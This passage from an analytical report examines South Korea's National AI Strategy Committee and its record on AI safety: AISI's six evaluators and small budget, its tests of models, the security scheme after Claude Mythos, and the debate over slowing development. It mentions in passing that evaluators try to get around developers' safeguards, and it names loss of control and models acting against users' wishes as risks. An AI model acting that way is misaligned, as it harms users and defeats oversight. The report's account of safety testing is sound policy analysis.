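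The Electronic Times pieces are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because 박 wrote all of them. In a column of 2 September, 박 wrote that the push for government-wide AI policy had weakened during the gap, and welcomed Ha as an expert with the president's full confidence. Throughout these articles, 박 wants the committee to do more, and faster, and assumes that becoming a top three AI power is the right goal.

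Civil society groups have questioned the goal itself. In January 2026, 17 organisations commented jointly on the draft Action Plan, according to MLex's *South Korea civil society submits comments on AI action plan* (2026). They objected that the draft promoted the development and use of AI without dealing adequately with its risks, the accountability of companies or people's means of redress. They also saw no democratic framework for governing AI, and feared that a larger role for the National Intelligence Service would expand surveillance. The final plan still gives the service ten recommendations, but allows it to act on AI security in the private sector only when the responsible ministry asks, and requires it to report its activities and budget to parliament in line with the law. These limits partly answer the objection about surveillance. The other objections concern the balance of the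 whole plan, which still has the three-pillar structure that the committee announced at the launch.

Jeong Jong-o, a columnist for iNews24, raised a different objection in *AI미래기획수석은 'AI 수석'만이 아니다* (2026). The AI senior secretary's office is also responsible for science, population and climate policy, and Jeong worried that the government treated all three as if they existed to serve AI. Jeong wrote that the science ministry already behaved like a ministry of AI.

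### From subcommittees to projects

Ha used the committee's first anniversary to announce that it would now concentrate on projects and their outcomes, as Money Today's *One Year Since Inauguration of National AI Strategy Committee* reported. The first-year report and most of the work behind it had been organised by subcommittee. The main projects are three "mega-projects", on semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI (AI that controls robots and other machines), and seven others under the name SEED. A week earlier, Financial News' *AI policy shifts from strategy to execution* (2026) had reported that Ha was also setting concrete performance goals.

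The government moved Kim Kyung-man, an official who had run major AI projects, to the committee on 21 September, according to ZDNet Korea (2026) in *'정책통' 엄열·'실행력' 김경만*. The committee set up seven task forces at its 6 November meeting.

This is close to what Park had asked for in September, under a headline that called the body the national AI "results" committee. It could also make the committee easier to judge, if the committee publishes a starting figure and a date for each project. Ha's favourite standard, results that citizens can feel, is too vague to judge the committee by.

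The change does less to address the round table's complaint about the control tower's role. When the new appointments were announced, 장's *李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다* (2026) described a division of labour in which the presidential office coordinates the ministries, the committee handles long-term strategy and the science ministry carries out policy. Ha claimed a much larger role for the committee in his inaugural address, which Money Today covered in *Newly appointed Vice Chairman Ha Jeong-woo of the AI Strategy Committee* (2026). He promised to settle disputes between ministries and clear obstacles to the mega-projects. Yet on the day it appointed him, the presidential office also created its own secretary for carrying out mega-projects and appointed Lee Won-ju, an energy ministry official, so the committee, the secretary and the science ministry could all claim credit if a data centre opens on time.

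The 17 organisations gain little from the new approach because the three mega-projects are all industrial. The approach also does not guard against another gap. Ha and Im left because the ruling party wanted them as candidates, and Ha has announced nothing to stop a party from recruiting the next vice-chair the same way.

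## What the record shows about AI safety

The civil society groups complained that the draft Action Plan promoted AI without adequately addressing its risks. The record mostly supports them. The committees did some work on risk, most of it on hacking and other security threats, and left the testing of AI models to AISI, a small institute that neither committee controlled.

### From a subcommittee to a special committee

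Yoon's committee had a subcommittee for safety and trust. Money Today listed the Strategy Committee's ten subcommittees on the committee's first anniversary, and none has safety in its name. They cover technology and infrastructure, science, industry, public services, data, society, defence and security, global cooperation, education and talent, and "AI democracy".

This looks like a demotion, but the organisation chart isn't enough to prove it, and there is little record of what the old subcommittee did. Yoon's officials set up a separate body to coordinate ministries' work on the dangers of AI. On 28 March 2025 the National Security Office brought together officials from seven agencies, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *「National AI Security Consultative Group」 Launched* (2025). Wang Yunjong, the deputy national security adviser, warned them about both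 the misuse of AI and the loss of control over it. The National Intelligence Service became the group's secretariat. The presidential committee on digital government took part, but the National AI Committee was not listed as a participant. One of the security office's deputy directors sat on the AI committee, so the committee's members may have known about the group's work.

Under Lee, work on AI safety is spread over several bodies. The defence and security subcommittee's main reported results, such as a larger AI organisation in the defence ministry, help the armed forces use AI rather than make AI safer. The society subcommittee worked on job security. Losing work to AI is a real risk, but a different one from a model that helps an attacker or acts against its users' wishes. The global cooperation subcommittee's work is closer to AI safety, as it started a consultation body on international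 AI governance in June 2026. The special committee on security has the clearest record of work on a danger from AI models, namely hacking.

One of the seven task forces that the committee created on 6 November 2026 may deal with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The newspaper Seoul Shinmun listed "superintelligence response" among the keywords of its report on the meeting, *AI 입법 중복 막는다* (2026), along with "cyber resilience" and "K-AI ecosystem". This is thin evidence, because a keyword does not establish that such a task force exists, and "response" could mean either guarding against superintelligent systems or competing to build them.

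### What AISI does

AISI opened on 27 November 2024, six months after the AI Seoul Summit and two months after Yoon launched his committee. It is based in Seongnam, south of Seoul, and is attached to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded research body. The AI Basic Act has given it a legal basis since January 2026, under the science ministry.

The Strategy Committee's listed powers do not include directing AISI. Ha told reporters on 31 August 2026 that the committee reviews AI spending and gives an opinion, but that the budget ministry makes the decision, according to iNews24's *하정우 "프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야"* (2026). The committee could therefore argue for a larger AISI.

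AISI's evaluators check whether a model can help with a cyberattack, whether it gives out dangerous biological information and whether they can get around its developer's safeguards. The institute tests both Korean and foreign models, and its work now includes how agents behave when they act on their own, as 정 (2026) reported in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다*. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because an evaluator has to give the agent tools in a simulated environment and watch it through a whole task, often many times. This takes more computing power than asking a chatbot a list of questions.

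AISI's director, Kim Myung-joo, described its first two years in a ZDNet Korea interview, *AI 위험은 이제 시작* (2026). AISI carried out the safety evaluation for the state's project to develop Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other services run on. It took part in assessments for the internet company Kakao and for the National Assembly before they put AI to use, and it studied the safety of agents with a research institute in Singapore. Testing in Korea is useful, Kim pointed out, because the same model can get different safety results in Korean and in English. A good score abroad therefore doesn't show that a model is safe for Korean users.

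AISI supplies evidence, and the company or the government decides what to do with it. AISI cannot approve or stop a release, or make a developer hand over a model beforehand. Kim said that companies do not give evaluators access just because the evaluators want it, and wants to secure access through diplomacy and law.

Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to compel access either, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It relies on the goodwill of the leading companies, yet it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. The lack of legal power alone therefore doesn't explain the weaker position of Korea's AISI. Expertise probably matters too, since a developer gains more from giving access to a team that is likely to find vulnerabilities.

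There is also a conflict of interest. The science ministry runs the foundation model project, and AISI, the institute that evaluates the project's safety, belongs to the same ministry. A critical result would embarrass the ministry, though that does not mean AISI has been lenient.

### Six evaluators

The best-known figures on AISI come from Lee Jeong-heon, a ruling Democratic Party lawmaker on the science committee, who obtained data from the science ministry and AISI and released them on 28 September 2026. AISI's evaluation office had seven employees, of whom one handled law and standards and six tested models, according to *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026).

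Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) presents its headline figures of six people in South Korea, 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States as counts of safety evaluators, but the figures measure different things.

| Country | Staff | Who the figure covers | Budget for 2026 (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 | Technical evaluators in one office of AISI | 8.9 billion |
| Britain | About 200 | Everyone at the institute | About 121.6 billion |
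| United States | 34, with a plan for 80 | "Related" staff | About 23.2 billion |
| Japan | 31, with a plan for 60 this year | "Related" staff | Over 80 billion |

A fairer comparison with Britain uses the British institute's technical staff, who number more than 100. Some of them may do research rather than evaluation, and the Korean figure of six leaves out AISI's researchers outside the evaluation office. Even so, the gap is too wide for differences in definition to explain. The American comparison is less certain because "related" staff could include people who never test a model.

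The budgets are a little easier to compare, since AISI's figure covers the whole institute. Britain spends nearly 14 times AISI's 8.9 billion won, and the United States about 2.6 times. AISI's budget is also less than a thousandth of the 9.9 trillion won in the committee's list of AI projects for 2026. AISI is the body responsible for AI risk, but other ministries may pay for safety work under other names, so its budget may not be all that the state spends on it.

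AISI has five servers with graphics processors for running AI models, two of them rented from a private cloud company. Lee Jeong-heon's office argued that these are too few to test models with trillions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or models without safeguards. The British institute has priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion.

Lee Jeong-heon used the figures to argue that the AI Basic Act should be amended to give AISI control of its own budget and appointments, because ETRI's structure makes it hard to recruit specialists and evaluate independently. As an advocate for the change, Lee Jeong-heon had a reason to pick the starkest comparison, but he belongs to the governing party and the Korean figures came from the government.

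Kim Myung-joo, AISI's director, did not dispute them, telling ZDNet Korea that Britain led the field in evaluation and that Korea was building capacity to catch up. In the November interview Kim described new projects but mentioned no increase in staff or budget. AISI had asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, where companies could test risky models without endangering other systems. It also planned a website, for early 2027 at the soonest, where people could report harm from AI. On 12 November AISI and the ministry had recruited 80 members of the public to report errors and dangers, which AISI checks and passes on to the companies. Kim said AISI could not do every evaluation itself and wanted specialist private firms to take on particular fields. That is sensible, since testing for chemical weapons and testing for addiction among teenagers need different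 experts, though with a team of six AISI would need outside help in any case.

### Security after Claude Mythos

The committee's most concrete work on risk followed the appearance of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Mythos found a software flaw that people had missed for 27 years, raising fears that AI could soon break through existing defences. iNews24 reported in August that the special committee on security had followed developments since then and was working on a scheme for reporting such flaws.

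The scheme combines a vulnerability disclosure policy with coordinated disclosure. A vulnerability disclosure policy is an organisation's published rules for outsiders who look for flaws in its systems. Coordinated disclosure means that whoever finds a flaw reports it privately and gives the organisation time to fix it before anyone publishes the details. The Korean version is meant to run continuously and to use AI to search for flaws. The committee continued this work during its leadership gap. A pilot was already under way when it held a seminar on 18 June 2026 on making the scheme permanent, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, '보안취약점 상시 신고제' 제도화 논의* (2026).

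In September the committee announced that it would make security a basic principle at every stage of an AI model's development and operation, as 박 (2026) reported in *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다*. In the same announcement, it promised an AI model for the armed forces and support for a defence AI law.

Mythos also strengthened the case for building Korean models. In June Anthropic blocked access from abroad to its top models. Financial News' *"미국산 AI 차단에 날벼락"* (2026) described alarm in the Korean security industry about depending on foreign software for the country's defences. The government now plans its own cybersecurity model, nicknamed "K-Mythos". *KISIA 회장 "한국, 보안 잘하는 나라"* (김, 2026) reported that the industry's association wants to bring in the expertise of 340 security firms.

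A reporting scheme makes software safer regardless of who attacks it, and a domestic model would help defenders if foreign companies denied them access again. Neither is a way to determine whether a particular AI model is safe to release. A Korean model with Mythos's abilities would be one of the systems that AISI most needs to test.

### The committee's answer to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the most advanced AI should develop at a controlled pace. *AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* (2026), a column in the Electronic Times, said that the heads of the leading AI companies were now asking for development to slow down. The Strategy Committee held a seminar on the question on 1 October.

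Ha accepted that the dangers had grown, but the committee proposed to keep developing Korean frontier models (the most capable models) while strengthening verification and control even faster, as 박 reported that day.

Kim Sung-hoon, chief executive of Upstage, a Korean company that develops language models, said that slowing AI development in Korea would preserve the gap with the big foreign companies and deepen the country's dependence on them. Ha wants Korea to have a say in international safety rules and argued that the country must first be able to build strong AI itself, according to ZDNet Korea's *하정우 부위원장 "AI 속도 늦추기보다 개발·평가 역량 함께 키워야"* (2026). Ha put Korea's frontier capability at about third in the world.

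Competition is a convincing reason for Korea not to slow down alone. It is a much weaker reason to reject an agreement under which the leading countries slow down together, because the gap would not grow. Kim Sung-hoon was open to such an agreement, but only after Korea has AI that can improve itself, which is the kind of system that worries many supporters of a slowdown. This reverses Ha's order, in which safety is supposed to advance at least as fast as capability. Upstage, which Kim runs, would benefit commercially from the order he prefers.

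The argument about influence is weaker, because a country can gain influence without building models. Kim Myung-joo expects national safety institutes' evaluations to influence governments' decisions about whether to control a model. Expanding AISI would cost far less than catching up with American and Chinese developers.

The speakers quoted in iNews24's *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"* (2026) questioned whether Korea was ready to continue developing AI, but none called for it to slow down. Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, argued that the law's existing categories (high-impact uses and very large training runs) are not enough. A frontier model can do many things its developers did not foresee, so it may be dangerous outside the listed uses, and the amount of computation used to train it is only a rough guide to what it can do. Lee Han-ul,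 vice-president of the AI security company AIM Intelligence, said Korea needs to be able to evaluate and control models independently while working with other countries.

The most damaging objection came from Lee Jeong-heon, who had shown three days before the seminar that six people did the state's technical evaluation. A promise to make verification advance faster than capability means little until the state has more evaluators and AISI has a larger budget.

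### Bills on high-risk models

Members of parliament have proposed to fill some of the gaps. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, they introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act. 안 (2026) surveyed these bills in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*.

The most ambitious bill on safety came from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine colleagues on 3 August. It would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The sponsors argue that the act has only general rules on high-impact AI and no proper system for dangerous models or the cyber threats they create. Their bill would partly meet Choi's objection, because the state could act on the danger a model poses as well as on its use or the computation behind it.

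Two bills from the Democratic Party are narrower. Kim Hyun's would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems. Chae Hyun-il's would require public bodies to do a security review before using AI, control its access to their systems and prevent leaks of public data. Other bills would loosen the rules, for instance by exempting simple photo edits from the duty to label AI content, so the nine together are not a shift towards stricter regulation.

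By 7 August, seven of the bills had gone to parliament's science committee and two were open for public comment. The Strategy Committee's legislative framework could help Kim Sung-won's bill because the bill amends the AI Basic Act instead of creating a new law. It could also hurt the bill because the framework discourages new duties for companies. If the bill passes, someone will have to test models before the state can designate them, and AISI would need more evaluators and a right of access to do that testing.
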